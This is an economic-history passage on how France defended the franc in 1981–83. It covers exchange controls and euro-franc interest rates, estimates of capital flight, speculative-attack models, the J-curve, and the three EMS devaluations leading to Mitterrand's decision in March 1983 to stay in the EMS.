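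The only francs available in London were those already in foreign hands, so when many traders wanted to borrow them at once, the interest rate there shot up. Normally French banks would have borrowed cheaply in Paris and lent in London until the two rates met, but the ban on lending to non-residents prevented that. The Banque de France could therefore keep Paris interest rates at a level that suited French borrowers, while the London rate rose with the fear of devaluation.

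The required rate follows from simple arithmetic. A holder of francs will keep them only if the interest makes up for the expected loss against the mark. Suppose the mark is likely to rise by a percentage *d*, with probability *p*, within *n* days. Then, leaving aside any extra reward for risk and writing interest without compounding,

annual euro-franc rate − annual euro-mark rate ≈ *p* × *d* × 365 / *n*.

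An 8 per cent change is a realistic figure for *d*. As ministers bargained in Brussels in March 1983, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported that nearly all the governments regarded 8 per cent between the franc and the mark as the low end of the acceptable range (*France in currency row*, 1983). The table gives the extra interest needed, in per cent a year.

| Devaluation of 8 per cent expected within | If certain | If the chance is one in two |
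|---|---|---|
| One week | 416 | 208 |
| One month | 96 | 48 |
| Three months | 32 | 16 |
| One year | 8 | 4 |

Traders could accept annual interest rates of several hundred per cent because they borrowed for only a few days. A trader who borrows 1 million francs for a week at 416 per cent a year pays 80,000 francs in interest, which equals the gain from an 8 per cent rise in the mark. Realignments usually took place over a weekend, when the markets were closed, so the loan could be even shorter. For a loan from Friday to Monday, the break-even rate is over 970 per cent.

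Speculators who sold francs just before the March 1983 realignment gained less than the change in the official rate. The central rate moved by about 8 per cent, but the market rate moved by only about 3.5 per cent, because the franc went from the bottom of its old band to at or near the top of the new one. Each limit was 2.25 per cent from the central rate. A trader who expected to gain 3.5 per cent in a week could justify borrowing francs at about 180 per cent a year, and might pay more if they expected the franc to sink again within the new band.

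Galy suggested removing this profit by limiting each realignment to 4.5 per cent, so that the old and new bands would overlap and the market rate need not jump. But in the first five years of the EMS, traders often expected changes of 7 or 8 per cent.

The gap between euro-franc rates and Paris rates therefore tracked expected devaluation. If three-month francs paid 28 per cent a year in London and 16 per cent in Paris, the gap of 12 points a year was worth 3 per cent over the three months. That corresponds to about a three-in-eight chance of an 8 per cent devaluation. The measure is rough, because lenders also wanted compensation for risk and because Paris rates rose somewhat in a crisis too, so the gap left out any expected devaluation already reflected in them.

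Galy tested whether the two rates really contained different information. The test compared later movements of the franc with interest differentials, using the equation

annualised change in the exchange rate = *a* × (franc interest rate − foreign interest rate) + *b* + error.

If interest differentials reflect only expected exchange-rate changes, and traders make no systematic mistakes, the differentials should on average match the exchange-rate changes that follow. Galy tested this against the dollar, the mark and the ECU. The data rejected the hypothesis in every period with Paris interest rates, but not with London euro-franc rates. Exchange rates are so erratic that failing to reject the hypothesis is only weak support for it. But the contrast fits the view that expectations of devaluation affected interest rates in London and that controls largely kept them from affecting rates in Paris.

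By early 1983, borrowing francs had become too expensive for many speculators. *Treasury And Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations* (Cross, 1983) described speculation against the French and Belgian francs as prohibitively expensive. Traders sold dollars and other non-EMS currencies instead. This still put pressure on the franc, because buying marks with dollars pushed up the mark, and the EMS band obliged the Banque de France to hold the franc up with it.

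### How well the controls worked

The best evidence that the controls had some effect is the gap between franc interest rates in Paris and London. Wyplosz compared three-month rates in the two cities, which would have been almost identical if banks could have moved francs freely between them. Large gaps opened whenever the franc was under pressure and sometimes lasted for months. Without the controls, the Banque de France would have had to raise interest rates for French firms and households enough to match the expected devaluation. If an 8 per cent devaluation was probable within three months, annual rates might have had to rise by another 20 or 30 percentage points, at a time when 2 million people were out of work.

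The controls did not completely shield French interest rates from foreign influence. Galy also used a Granger test to check whether past changes in foreign interest rates helped to predict French ones. German rates did not help before 1979, but they did between the start of the EMS and mid-1985, both immediately and with a delay. The controls protected French rates better from the panic before a devaluation than from the ordinary influence of the Bundesbank.

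French importers legally avoided the limits on forward cover by asking foreign suppliers to invoice in francs, which moved the exchange risk to the supplier. The supplier could then sell the expected francs forward on the euro-franc market and add the cost to the price. For example, if euro-francs paid 25 per cent interest a year and euro-marks 5 per cent, a German firm due to receive francs in three months would lose about 5 per cent by selling them forward, so it would charge the French buyer about 5 per cent more.

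Galy found that francs accounted for an average of 33.4 per cent of import contracts from 1972 to 1981 and 38.3 per cent from 1982 to 1984. This before-and-after comparison does not account for other changes in those years, but the later average is higher than the share in any year of the earlier period, which ranged from 31.5 to 35.8 per cent. The rise is also surprising, because foreign suppliers would normally avoid being paid in a currency they expected to fall. Galy's explanation that French buyers pushed for franc invoices because they could not get cover themselves is therefore convincing. Galy concluded that the rules had worked less by rationing foreign currency than by making imports more expensive, which was an awkward side effect for a government already fighting inflation.

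Banque de France staff also tried to estimate the effect of the controls directly, on items such as leads and lags, forward cover and tourism. Galy gives the example of a study by P. Voisin of the 1983 travel rules. Voisin estimated that between 1970 and 1982, a 1 per cent rise in household income had increased French spending on foreign travel by 1.09 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of foreign travel had reduced it by 1.44 per cent. Voisin then used these relationships to predict spending in 1983. Actual spending, according to official figures, was about 13 per cent lower than predicted.

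The new rules came in at the end of March, so the effect while they applied was presumably somewhat larger than 13 per cent. But the method attributes the whole difference between forecast and outcome to the controls, including any forecasting error. It also treats the rules before 1983 as constant, though Galy notes they were not. And tourists who paid with undeclared cash would have lowered the official figure without spending any less abroad.

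Galy's broadest test compared France with 14 other industrial countries, six of which had no exchange controls. If controls reduce speculation, short-term capital flows and exchange rates should fluctuate less in countries that have them. The table shows some of the results for 1981–84. The capital flow figures are standard deviations of quarterly flows, as a percentage of exports plus imports. The exchange rate figures are standard deviations of quarterly percentage changes, against 13 currencies and against EMS currencies only.

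| | Exchange controls | Short-term capital flows | Rate against 13 currencies | Rate against EMS currencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | 4.90 | 1.86 | 1.29 |
| Italy | Yes | 4.14 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| West Germany | No | 4.25 | 1.88 | 0.80 |
| Netherlands | No | 2.54 | 2.03 | 1.00 |
| Britain | No | 5.85 | 3.40 | – |
| United States | No | 8.22 | 2.88 | – |

France had more variable capital flows than West Germany or the Netherlands, and the least stable currency in the EMS. Galy took this as a sign that the controls had limited effect. The comparison is not strong evidence, because governments impose controls when their currencies are already weak. Without controls, France would still have had high inflation and an overvalued currency, so West Germany is a poor guide to what would have happened. Quarterly data also miss the short panics that controls were mainly meant to contain,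 because money that leaves in early March and returns before the end of the month does not show up in the quarter's figures.

Wyplosz analysed data from 11 OECD members and found that capital controls were associated with lower but more volatile interest rates. There was little evidence that controls encouraged larger budget deficits, and no visible harm to growth from financial restrictions in general. Wyplosz argued that France could maintain a fixed exchange rate alongside high inflation only because of the controls.

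The French studies are more negative in tone but mostly agree on the facts. In *Mouvements de capitaux et crises de change au début des années quatre-vingt*, Ewenczyk and Davanne (1989) used the Banque de France's balance of payments statistics to separate speculative flows from other causes of imbalance between 1981 and 1986. They concluded that the controls had restricted the most speculative movements but could not prevent devaluations that the worsening foreign accounts had made necessary. Drumetz likewise found that controls can only delay an unavoidable change in the exchange rate. Galy reached the same view in July 1986, just after a new government had relaxed many of the rules, and may have been inclined to judge the controls harshly.

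Delay was useful to a government waiting for a world recovery. But the longer a currency is held up, the more it eventually has to adjust, and people have more reason to sell when they expect a bigger adjustment.

Large firms with foreign operations could escape the controls fairly easily, but small firms could not. Wyplosz notes that both big French carmakers, Peugeot and the state-owned Renault, set up financial subsidiaries in Geneva in the early 1980s. Drumetz adds that large banks and companies obtained official exemptions by arguing that the rules put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

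### How much of the reserve loss was capital flight?

France's net official monetary position, roughly its official reserves minus its official short-term foreign debts, fell by $5.0 billion in 1981 and $5.2 billion in 1982. The current account deficit was $4.8 billion in 1981, which at first sight explains almost the entire loss. In 1982 the deficit was $12 billion, more than twice that year's loss. On these figures alone, capital flight seems to have played no part in either year.

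That impression comes from counting all capital flows together. While money was leaving France, banks, public enterprises and other approved borrowers were bringing money in through foreign loans, and a net figure offsets one flow against the other. The BIS report has enough detail to separate them. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how much France needed and how it obtained the money.

| | 1981 | 1982 |
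|---|---|---|
| **Foreign currency needed for** | | |
| Current account deficit | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Net outflow of other long-term capital | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| Other short-term and unidentified flows | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| **Obtained from** | | |
| Officially authorised foreign borrowing | about 6 | 12.0 |
| Short-term inflows through banks | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Fall in the net official position | 5.0 | 5.2 |

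France needed about $19 billion in each of 1981 and 1982 to cover capital outflows and its current account deficit. Capital outflows made up about three-quarters of this sum in 1981 but less than two-fifths in 1982, when the current account deficit was the larger problem. A growing deficit also encouraged capital outflows, because it gave holders of francs another reason to expect a devaluation.

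Only part of the capital outflow was flight. Long-term outflows include ordinary business, such as French companies building factories abroad and banks lending to foreign customers. Galy's figure for net direct investment in 1981, 11.9 billion francs, is about $2 billion of that year's $10 billion in long-term outflows. A narrow definition of flight would count only the short-term and unidentified flows, which were about $4 billion in 1981 and a net zero in 1982. A broad definition would count every outflow in the table, about $14 billion in 1981 and $7 billion in 1982. The actual amount for each year probably lies between these figures, and the range cannot be narrowed much further with these statistics.

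Several weaknesses in the data add to the uncertainty:

- The short-term line is a remainder. The BIS says only that authorised borrowing in 1982 was about double its 1981 level, so the 1981 remainder could easily be half a billion dollars too high or too low.
- Unidentified flows contain illegal transfers but also mistakes in recording trade. Economists usually read them as hidden capital movements, and Galy warned that trade errors formed a growing part of them.
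- Capital flight can also hide in the trade deficit. If an importer arranges for a foreign supplier to overstate a bill and keep the difference in an account abroad, customs officers record a larger import.
- The current account figure is itself open to question. INSEE's estimate of what the nation had to obtain from abroad in 1982, 105 billion francs, comes to about $16 billion at that year's average exchange rate, against the BIS figure of $12 billion.
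- Changes in reserves understate how much the Banque de France did to support the franc. It often borrowed foreign currency from French banks through swaps, agreements to exchange currencies now and reverse the exchange later, and these softened the recorded losses.

Annual totals also hide the speed of the outflow. Importers who paid their bills ahead of schedule in May 1982 bought less currency in July, after the June devaluation, so much of the spring's capital flight had disappeared from the figures by December. West German figures show a single attack most clearly. Between mid-February and the third week of March 1983, about 12 billion marks of speculative money flowed into West Germany, and some 7 billion flowed out again before the end of March. Not all of it came from France, since traders were also selling dollars, Belgian francs and other currencies. But the five-week inflow was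 worth about $5 billion, as much as France's official position had lost in all of 1982.

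## Defending the franc: reserves, foreign loans and three devaluations

When holders of francs wanted marks or dollars that nobody else would sell at the official rate, the Banque de France had to supply them from its reserves. The French state and its companies borrowed abroad to refill those reserves. This was not enough to hold the rate, and France devalued the franc in October 1981, June 1982 and March 1983.

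### How intervention uses up reserves

Suppose importers want 100 million marks on a day when the franc is at the bottom of its band, at 2.45 francs to the mark. No private seller offers marks at that price, so the Banque de France sells 100 million marks from its reserves and takes in 245 million francs. If it did nothing more, French banks would run short of cash, short-term interest rates would rise, and some holders would keep their francs. A central bank that wants to spare borrowers the higher rates can lend the francs back to the banks, which economists call sterilisation. But holders then have as much reason to sell francs as before, and its reserves keep falling.

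France also spent reserves before the EMS rules obliged it to. The BIS reports that heavy intervention held the franc near the middle of its band in the autumn of 1982 and kept it level with a rising mark from December. The authorities let the franc drop to its lower limit only after the March 1983 elections. The steady rate may have reassured some holders, but it also gave anyone selling francs a better price.

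Italy did the opposite. Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, governor of the Banca d'Italia, told the Community's other central bank governors in April 1983 that the bank had squeezed the cash available to Italian banks and let the lira slide from the upper to the lower part of its band before the realignment (Comité des gouverneurs des banques centrales, *Procès-verbal de la 175e séance*, 1983). Speculators therefore had less to gain, and the money that came back afterwards restored Italy's reserves to their level of late February. But France lacked the room to do this, because the franc's margins were narrower than the lira's.

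### Why a run starts before the reserves are gone

The economist Paul Krugman showed in 1979 why a central bank cannot keep defending its currency until its foreign reserves run out. Shrewd speculators attack while the bank still has reserves, and their attack ends the fixed rate, as Jona-Lasinio (1999) explains in *Le Franc français et la récente crise monétaire européenne*. In 1984 Robert Flood and Peter Garber worked out the date of the attack for a simple case.

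The simple case starts from the central bank's balance sheet. The money it has issued, M, equals its domestic credit, D (what it has lent to the government and to banks), plus its reserves, R:

M = D + R

Under a fixed exchange rate, the public wants to hold a constant amount of money. Domestic credit grows at an annual rate μ, and people swap the extra francs for foreign currency, so reserves fall by as much as credit rises. Once the reserves run out, the currency floats and loses value at the rate μ. Interest rates rise to make up for that loss, and for each percentage point they rise, people want to hold about α per cent less money.

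The table uses made-up figures. The central bank has issued 100 units of money, backed by 80 of domestic credit and 20 of reserves. Credit grows by 10 per cent a year, and α is 1. The official price of foreign currency is 100. The last column gives the "shadow rate", the price the market would set if the reserves had already run out, which equals 100 × (D / M) × e^(αμ).

| Years from the start | Domestic credit | Reserves if nobody attacks | Shadow rate |
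|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 88.4 |
| 0.5 | 84.1 | 15.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 88.4 | 11.6 | 97.7 |
| 1.23 | 90.5 | 9.5 | 100.0 |
| 1.5 | 92.9 | 7.1 | 102.7 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 108.0 |
| 2.23 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 110.5 |

Nobody attacks after six months, because speculators who bought up all the reserves would pay 100 for foreign currency that would then be worth only 93. After two years they would be certain to profit, paying 100 for currency worth 108. But each of them would want to buy before the others, so the attack comes earlier, after about 15 months, when the shadow rate reaches 100. The bank still has reserves of 9.5 that day and loses them all at once, because people exchange exactly the amount of money they no longer want to hold.

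The date of the attack, in years, is

T = (1 / μ) × ln(M / D₀) − α,

where D₀ is domestic credit at the start. The first term is the time the reserves would last if nobody attacked, so the attack comes α years before they would have run out. In the example that is a full year.

Foreign loans postpone the attack. If the government in the example borrows 10 abroad and deposits the money with the central bank, reserves rise to 30, credit net of that deposit falls to 70, and the attack comes about 16 months later than it otherwise would. But credit still grows at 10 per cent a year, and the government now owes 10 to foreigners.

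The formula cannot predict the timing of the French crises. They usually ended in a realignment rather than a float, so speculators could hope for a sudden gain of about 8 per cent, which is impossible in the model. France could also borrow from other central banks, and exchange controls slowed sales of francs. The model still explains why the Banque de France could not plan on using nearly all its reserves, and why it lost them in bursts.

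Jona-Lasinio contrasts this with models of self-fulfilling attacks, in which speculators sell because they expect the government to change its policy if a crisis breaks out. In an example from the economist Maurice Obstfeld, a central bank has reserves of 10 billion, and two traders each hold 6 billion of its currency. If one trader sells, the bank pays out 6 billion, the exchange rate holds and the trader loses the dealing costs. If both sell, the bank cannot pay out 12 billion, the currency falls and both traders profit. Each trader's best choice depends on what the other does, so the currency can either hold or collapse with the same reserves and the same economy.

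The two kinds of attack call for different remedies. In Obstfeld's example, a loan of 3 billion would deter both traders without any change in government policy. In Krugman's model, a loan only delays the currency's fall unless the government stops the growth of credit.

France was closer to Krugman's case, because its inflation and current account deficit gave speculators good reason to expect a lower franc. Their expectations still affected the timing of devaluation. In November 1981 Delors's adviser Jérôme Vignon worried that poor trade figures would lead traders to expect another devaluation and sell francs. As Eloire and Dallery explain his warning, this selling could then force the authorities to devalue sooner than they wished.

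### Borrowed reserves

By the end of 1982 France was defending the franc with borrowed money. Elisabeth Guigou, an adviser to Mitterrand, wrote in a confidential note of 7 January 1983 that all the reserves were borrowed. On 24 January she put net foreign debt for 1982 at between $9 billion and $12 billion. Eloire and Dallery, who found both notes, quote only a phrase from the second, so the figure could be either the year's new borrowing or the total outstanding. New borrowing is more likely, because the BIS put officially authorised foreign borrowing in 1982, after repayments, at $12 billion.

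Guigou was presumably leaving out gold, which France had held in large quantities since long before 1981. France could borrow against the gold, but selling it quickly would have lowered its price and made the emergency public.

In the autumn of 1982, the French state borrowed $4 billion from an international group of banks, and state-owned companies also raised money abroad. In May 1983, when the austerity plan was already in place, the European Community lent France 4 billion ECU, a little under $4 billion.

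Without the 1982 loans, France could not have kept its exchange rate for the year. If lenders had refused and nothing else had changed, its official position, which fell by $5.2 billion, would have fallen more than three times as much. Even with the loans, French reserves other than gold fell by $5.7 billion, the second-largest fall, after Italy's, in the BIS's group of leading industrial countries.

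Borrowing on this scale had a growing cost. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, each year's borrowing of $12 billion would add $1.2 billion a year to the current account deficit. Debts in dollars also became more expensive as the franc fell. A debt of $12 billion was worth 68 billion francs at the exchange rate of late 1981 and 85 billion a year later.

Lenders were becoming cautious too. The BIS describes banks cutting back their lending, first to eastern Europe and then to Latin America, as large debtors ran into trouble. France was a much safer borrower and had just doubled its foreign borrowing, so lenders were not about to cut it off at the end of 1982. But the government could not count on doubling its borrowing again. Mauroy told the National Assembly on 6 April, in his *Déclaration de politique générale* (1983), that borrowing had been unavoidable but could not have continued at the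 previous year's pace without risk.

The alternative lender was the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends foreign currency to countries in difficulty on condition that they change their policies. In *The spectre of the 1983 French financial crisis*, Warlouzet used the archives of the West German and British governments and the Bundesbank. He concludes that fear of a financial crisis and of IMF intervention brought about the turning point of March 1983.

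### Why a devaluation first makes the trade balance worse

Devaluation was supposed to reduce the need for loans, but at first it increased it. Import prices rise before trade volumes adjust, so the trade balance worsens before it improves, tracing a J on a graph. Eloire and Dallery associate the idea with Joan Robinson's 1937 work and put the delay at 12 to 18 months.

The table uses made-up figures to show the effect on a country that exports 100 a quarter and imports 110. A devaluation raises the price of foreign currency by 10 per cent. Exporters keep their prices fixed in francs, and foreign suppliers keep theirs fixed in marks or dollars. Price elasticities grow as people have time to react.

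| | Price elasticity of exports and of imports | Exports | Imports | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the devaluation | – | 100 | 110 | −10 |
| Just after | 0 | 100 | 121 | −21 |
| After 6 months | 0.3 | 103 | 117.4 | −14.4 |
| After 12 months | 0.5 | 105 | 115 | −10 |
| After 18 months | 0.8 | 108 | 111.3 | −3.3 |

If the elasticities stop rising at 0.4, the deficit settles at about 12 and the devaluation has permanently widened it. Charles and colleagues' estimates suggest that French elasticities were too low for a devaluation to narrow the deficit through prices alone. Exporters can weaken the effect further by keeping their foreign prices unchanged and taking the gain as profit.

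Earlier French devaluations look more encouraging, though they cannot show what a devaluation would have done without restraint on demand. Eloire and Dallery point out that the trade balance recovered spectacularly within months of the devaluations of 1958 and 1969, which they put at 20 and 17.5 per cent. But Mauroy's speech lists stabilisation plans in 1957–58 and in the autumn of 1968, so governments were also restraining demand around both devaluations.

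The J-curve was especially awkward for France because its EMS devaluations came so close together. The second came eight months after the first, and the third nine months after that. Since the benefits took 12 to 18 months to arrive, the second and third devaluations each raised import prices before the previous one had delivered its full benefits. The published trade figures stayed bad, which led traders to expect another devaluation.

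### The three realignments in numbers

The franc fell against the mark by more than each announced devaluation, because West Germany revalued the mark at the same time. The changes below come from Banco de España's *Exchange rate realignments*, a table of every change in EMS rates.

| Date agreed | Franc | Mark | Calculation | Rise in the price of a mark in francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1981 | −3% | +5.5% | 1.055 / 0.97 | 8.8% |
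| 12 June 1982 | −5.75% | +4.25% | 1.0425 / 0.9425 | 10.6% |
| 21 March 1983 | −2.5% | +5.5% | 1.055 / 0.975 | 8.2% |
| All three together | −10.9% | +16.0% | 1.088 × 1.106 × 1.082 | 30.2% |

The official price of a mark in francs rose by 30 per cent in under 18 months, so the franc lost 23 per cent of its value against the mark. The franc fell less against most other EMS currencies, and its rate against the Italian lira did not change in two of the three realignments.

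A French government had good reason to want the adjustment split this way. Without a German revaluation, France would have had to announce a devaluation of 7.6 per cent in March 1983 to reach the same rate against the mark, three times the figure it did announce. The revaluation also disadvantaged West Germany by making its goods more expensive in every other EMS country, including France.

### From the refusal of May 1981 to the first devaluation

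Mitterrand could have devalued on taking office and blamed his predecessor. Chevènement and Rocard, who disagreed about most economic questions, both wanted a large, immediate devaluation without waiting for France's partners. Mitterrand refused, partly for diplomatic reasons. In a September 1981 briefing note, Stasse described the EMS as an oasis of monetary stability and a symbol of European cooperation. A unilateral devaluation would have broken the rule that all members had to agree.

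Because the government refused to devalue, the Banque de France spent more than four months selling foreign currency at a rate that few people expected to last, and buyers profited at its expense when the rate changed. The government also missed the one moment when voters would have accepted a devaluation as a problem inherited from its predecessor. The economist Jean Denizet told French officials in October 1983 that France should have devalued by 15 to 20 per cent just after the June 1981 elections.

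The devaluation of 4 October 1981 was comparatively small. France devalued by 3 per cent alongside Italy, while West Germany and the Netherlands each revalued by 5.5 per cent. Delors also obtained a freeze on 15 billion francs of public spending, a little under half a per cent of GDP. Eloire and Dallery present the freeze as Delors's success inside his own government and mention no foreign demand for it. But France's partners had an obvious interest in it, because a government that devalues and keeps stimulating demand will probably need to devalue again.

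The rest of the expansion continued, and French inflation stayed above West Germany's. France also lost some of the advantage it had gained by devaluing, because other countries devalued too. In February 1982 Denmark devalued by 3 per cent and Belgium by 8.5 per cent, which left the French franc about 6 per cent higher against the Belgian franc than before France's own devaluation.

### June 1982: a devaluation with a price freeze

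In a note of 26 May 1982, the presidential adviser Jacques Attali recommended a French devaluation and German revaluation totalling 12 per cent, and floating the franc if France could not get this. The devaluation and revaluation that ministers agreed on 12 June added up to only 10 per cent, though the exact change in the rate between the franc and the mark was 10.6 per cent.

This time France adopted a full programme, which Mauroy and Delors presented the next day:

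- a freeze on prices and incomes, followed by closely supervised negotiations that limited increases to 3 per cent;
- inflation targets of 10 per cent for 1982 and 8 per cent for 1983;
- a ceiling of 3 per cent of GDP on the public deficit;
- changes to the financing of unemployment insurance and social security.

Eloire and Dallery put the length of the freeze at four months but quote an earlier study by Fulla that puts it at six. Four is closer, since the freeze lasted from mid-June to the end of October.

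The freeze protected the devaluation. When foreign currency becomes 10 per cent more expensive, French goods gain an advantage only if French costs rise by less than 10 per cent. Higher import prices push up the cost of living, workers ask for matching pay rises, firms raise their prices, and within a year or two the advantage has gone. At 1982 rates of pay growth, this could have happened quickly. A freeze temporarily stops wages and prices from following import prices, although pressure to raise them can build up in the meantime.

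France's partners had their own reason to care about this, because if French costs rose again, France would ask for another realignment within a year. The BIS wrote in its 1983 report that a realignment succeeds only if the devaluing country backs it with adequate domestic measures, and that the burden grows the longer the country waits.

The June realignment eased pressure on the franc for about ten weeks. The franc jumped to the top of its new band but was losing ground again by the second half of August. Late in the year, the dollar began to fall. Feiertag (2013), in *La France, le dollar et l'Europe (1981-1989)*, argues that a falling dollar weakened the franc too, because it sent capital into marks. By December there were rumours of another realignment, and the Banque de France was intervening heavily.

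### The Brussels negotiations of March 1983

Pierre Werner, prime minister of Luxembourg, took part in the talks and reported to his parliament the day after they ended. In *Déclaration de Pierre Werner à la Chambre des Députés* (1983), he said that a moderate adjustment at the start of 1983 would have been the right course, but elections in West Germany and France had prevented it. Traders also knew the election dates, and once both countries had voted in early March, they expected a realignment at any moment.

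The finance ministers met in Brussels on Saturday 19 March, when speculation was at its height, and reached agreement only on Monday 21 March, shortly before a summit of Community leaders. Governments suspended official currency trading in the EMS countries that Monday, for the first time since the system began. The closure stopped the drain on reserves, but it also made clear that the old rates would not survive, so ministers had to agree on new ones or let the system break up.

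The main question was the size of the total change between the mark and the franc. French negotiators were not sure they would get a large enough change. Renaud de la Genière, governor of the Banque de France, told his fellow governors in April that the French had suggested widening the EMS bands as a fallback. Wider bands would have let the market add to a small official change. If ministers had agreed on 5 per cent, for example, a margin of 2.25 per cent would have allowed the mark to rise to about 7.4 per cent above its old central rate. With Italy's margin of 6 per cent, it could have risen by about 11.3 per cent.

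Karl Otto Pöhl, president of the Bundesbank, opposed the idea in Brussels because the members' declared aim was to narrow the bands. The French dropped the idea once they had a satisfactory total, 8 per cent by simple addition.

Werner complained of massive political pressure on the smaller countries, and said that some participants, whom he did not name, had wrongly tried to make them responsible for breaking up the system. During the talks, Denmark rejected a proposal that all the currencies at the bottom of the band should move by the same amount against the mark. Its central bank governor, Erik Hoffmeyer, explained in April that Denmark had ended wage indexation, limited pay rises to 4 per cent a year and seen long-term interest rates fall from 21 to 14.5 per cent. A large devaluation would have undone part of that progress.

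| Currency | Change in March 1983 | Rise in its price in francs |
|---|---|---|
| German mark | +5.5% | 8.2% |
| Dutch guilder | +3.5% | 6.2% |
| Danish krone | +2.5% | 5.1% |
| Belgian and Luxembourg francs | +1.5% | 4.1% |
| Italian lira | −2.5% | 0 |
| Irish pound | −3.5% | −1.0% |

France's partners also limited what its large steel industry could gain from the new rate. The ministers called on member countries to bring steel prices into line with the Community's guide prices in ECU without delay, so French steelmakers could not use the cheaper franc to undercut producers in Luxembourg and elsewhere.

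The main bargain was between France and West Germany, whose consent France needed most. Fulla writes that Delors announced new austerity measures four days after the German revaluation, in return for it, and that Mitterrand had committed himself, notably to the West German government, to strengthening the franc. Warlouzet concludes from archival research that Franco-German negotiations largely resolved the crisis. Werner gave much of the credit to the West German finance minister, who chaired the talks, and praised his patience.

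Speculators determined when this bargain had to be struck, but the demand for domestic restraint came from the governments and central banks that had to live with the new rate. The speculators wanted a lower franc and would have made money from one whatever France did with its budget. De la Genière valued this kind of pressure, telling the other governors that the EMS acted as a real brake on diverging policies and that the threat of currency crises made them a little wiser.

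The governors also discussed whether smaller, more frequent realignments would prevent such crises. Pöhl agreed that they would discourage speculation but thought them politically impossible. Inflation would be higher in countries that devalued regularly and lower in those that revalued, and the gap would grow. On this view, the crisis surrounding a realignment was useful because it discouraged countries from devaluing regularly.

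### The plan of March 1983

The plan that Delors presented on 25 March aimed to cut domestic demand by 65 billion francs. In a speech on 6 April, Mauroy said that 25 to 30 billion would come from public spending and 35 to 40 billion from households.

| Area | Main measures |
|---|---|
| State budget | Deficit of no more than 3 per cent of GDP in 1983 and 1984 |
| State-owned companies | 7 billion francs of savings at the large national enterprises |
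| Local authorities | 2 billion francs less borrowing |
| Social security | Balanced accounts, with a new levy of 1 per cent on taxable income |
| Taxpayers | A compulsory loan to the state, equal to 10 per cent of income tax and wealth tax |
| Saving | Better terms for housing savings and a higher ceiling on the main popular savings account |
| Money supply | Growth target for 1983 cut from 10 to 9 per cent |
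| Foreign travel | Strict limits on currency |

A household that paid 20,000 francs in income tax had to lend the state 2,000. Households that paid less than 5,000 francs in tax were exempt from the loan, and these made up 14 million of the 22 million tax households. The 1 per cent levy exempted only the 7 million poorest.

The plan was about as large as the expansion it followed. Its 65 billion francs equalled roughly 1.8 per cent of France's 1982 GDP, while Fonteneau and Gubian put the measures of 1981–82 at 1.7 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the state had to repay the compulsory loan and households could cover part of the cost by saving less.

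Mauroy insisted that the plan differed from the seven stabilisation plans that French governments had adopted since the Liberation. Those had relied mainly on tight money, which left firms short of cash and cut their investment. His plan raised no taxes or social charges on business, kept 45 billion francs of special credits for company investment, and protected the state's funds for the nationalised industrial groups. Mauroy was asking the Assembly for a vote of confidence and so stressed what he had spared, but the measures support him on this point. Most of the burden fell on consumption, and cutting consumption was also the quickest way to reduce imports.

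He also described the plan as a continuation of existing policy, whereas Fulla presents it as France's side of a bargain with West Germany. The contents fit both accounts. The 3 per cent ceiling and the 8 per cent inflation target dated from June 1982, before the Brussels talks. The compulsory loan and the levy were new, and the government was in such a hurry that it asked Parliament for power to enact measures by ordinance. Foreign pressure probably affected the plan's size and timing more than its general direction.

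By October 1983, according to Denizet, France had largely rebuilt its reserves, although the Community's loan in May had supplied part of them.

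## How Mitterrand decided in March 1983

In the winter of 1982–83 the franc was heading for another fall, and Mitterrand had two options. He could negotiate a third devaluation with France's partners, stay in the EMS and tighten austerity, or he could take the franc out of the EMS and let it float.

Floating the franc would not have spared France austerity. According to Galeazzi and Duchaussoy, supporters of floating wanted to combine austerity with an exit from the EMS. Speculators would have attacked a floating franc even harder, which would have made austerity more necessary. But the government would no longer have had to align its policies with those of its partners.

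### The two camps and their arguments

In *France's 1983 “turn toward austerity” as a regulatory process*, Eloire (2020) used archives, memoirs and journalists' books to identify who took part in the argument. The table lists the main participants at the start of 1983.

| | For staying in the EMS | For floating the franc |
|---|---|---|
| President's staff | François Stasse, Elisabeth Guigou, Christian Sautter, Jean-Louis Bianco, Jacques Attali | Alain Boublil, Charles Salzmann, André Rousselet |
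| Prime minister's office | Pierre Mauroy, Jean Peyrelevade, Henri Guillaume, Bernard Brunhes | – |
| Finance ministry | Jacques Delors, Philippe Lagayette, Jean-Baptiste de Foucauld | – |
| Other ministers | – | Pierre Bérégovoy, Laurent Fabius, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, Gaston Defferre |
| Business | – | Jean Riboud, head of the oil services company Schlumberger; Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, press owner |

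Mauroy called those who wanted to float the franc the "evening visitors", because Mitterrand received them in the evening in the library of the Élysée, the presidential palace. Mitterrand had asked Attali to bring the group together in August 1982. Attali went to its meetings, but he also met Stasse, Guigou, Sautter and Bianco every day to work on the case against floating.

The advisers who wanted to stay in the EMS argued that further expansion would widen the trade deficit and drain the reserves. France would then have to leave anyway and ask for a loan from the IMF, which would impose its own austerity. Eloire and Dallery found this reasoning in several notes from December 1982. Stasse expected a policy of domestic expansion to end at the IMF within 18 months, while Guigou predicted France's "cardiac arrest" within six.

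*Les mondes de François Mitterrand*, a memoir by the president's diplomatic adviser (Védrine, 1996), quotes a further warning that Guigou gave Mitterrand on 21 February 1983. She wrote that France had borrowed 90 billion francs abroad in 1982 and could borrow no more without conditions. She warned that if the franc left the EMS, France would have to ask the European Community or the IMF for money before the end of the year and accept a recovery plan from outside. France stayed in the EMS but still needed a Community loan that May.

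Sautter estimated in January that the franc would fall by about 10 per cent if it left the EMS then, making France's foreign debt heavier. On a debt of $12 billion, the extra cost would have been about 9 billion francs. A 10 per cent fall would have raised the price of a mark by about 11 per cent, not much more than the 8.2 per cent that ministers agreed in Brussels in March, but nobody could be sure a floating franc would stop there. Other central banks had to help France defend the new rate within the EMS, whereas France would have had only its borrowed reserves and higher interest rates to support the franc if it left.

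Mauroy said in an interview that leaving the EMS risked a very steep fall in the franc, above all against the dollar. Such a fall would have made oil and other imports priced in dollars more expensive and raised inflation. He also rejected the claim that floating the franc would have given French industry some relief.

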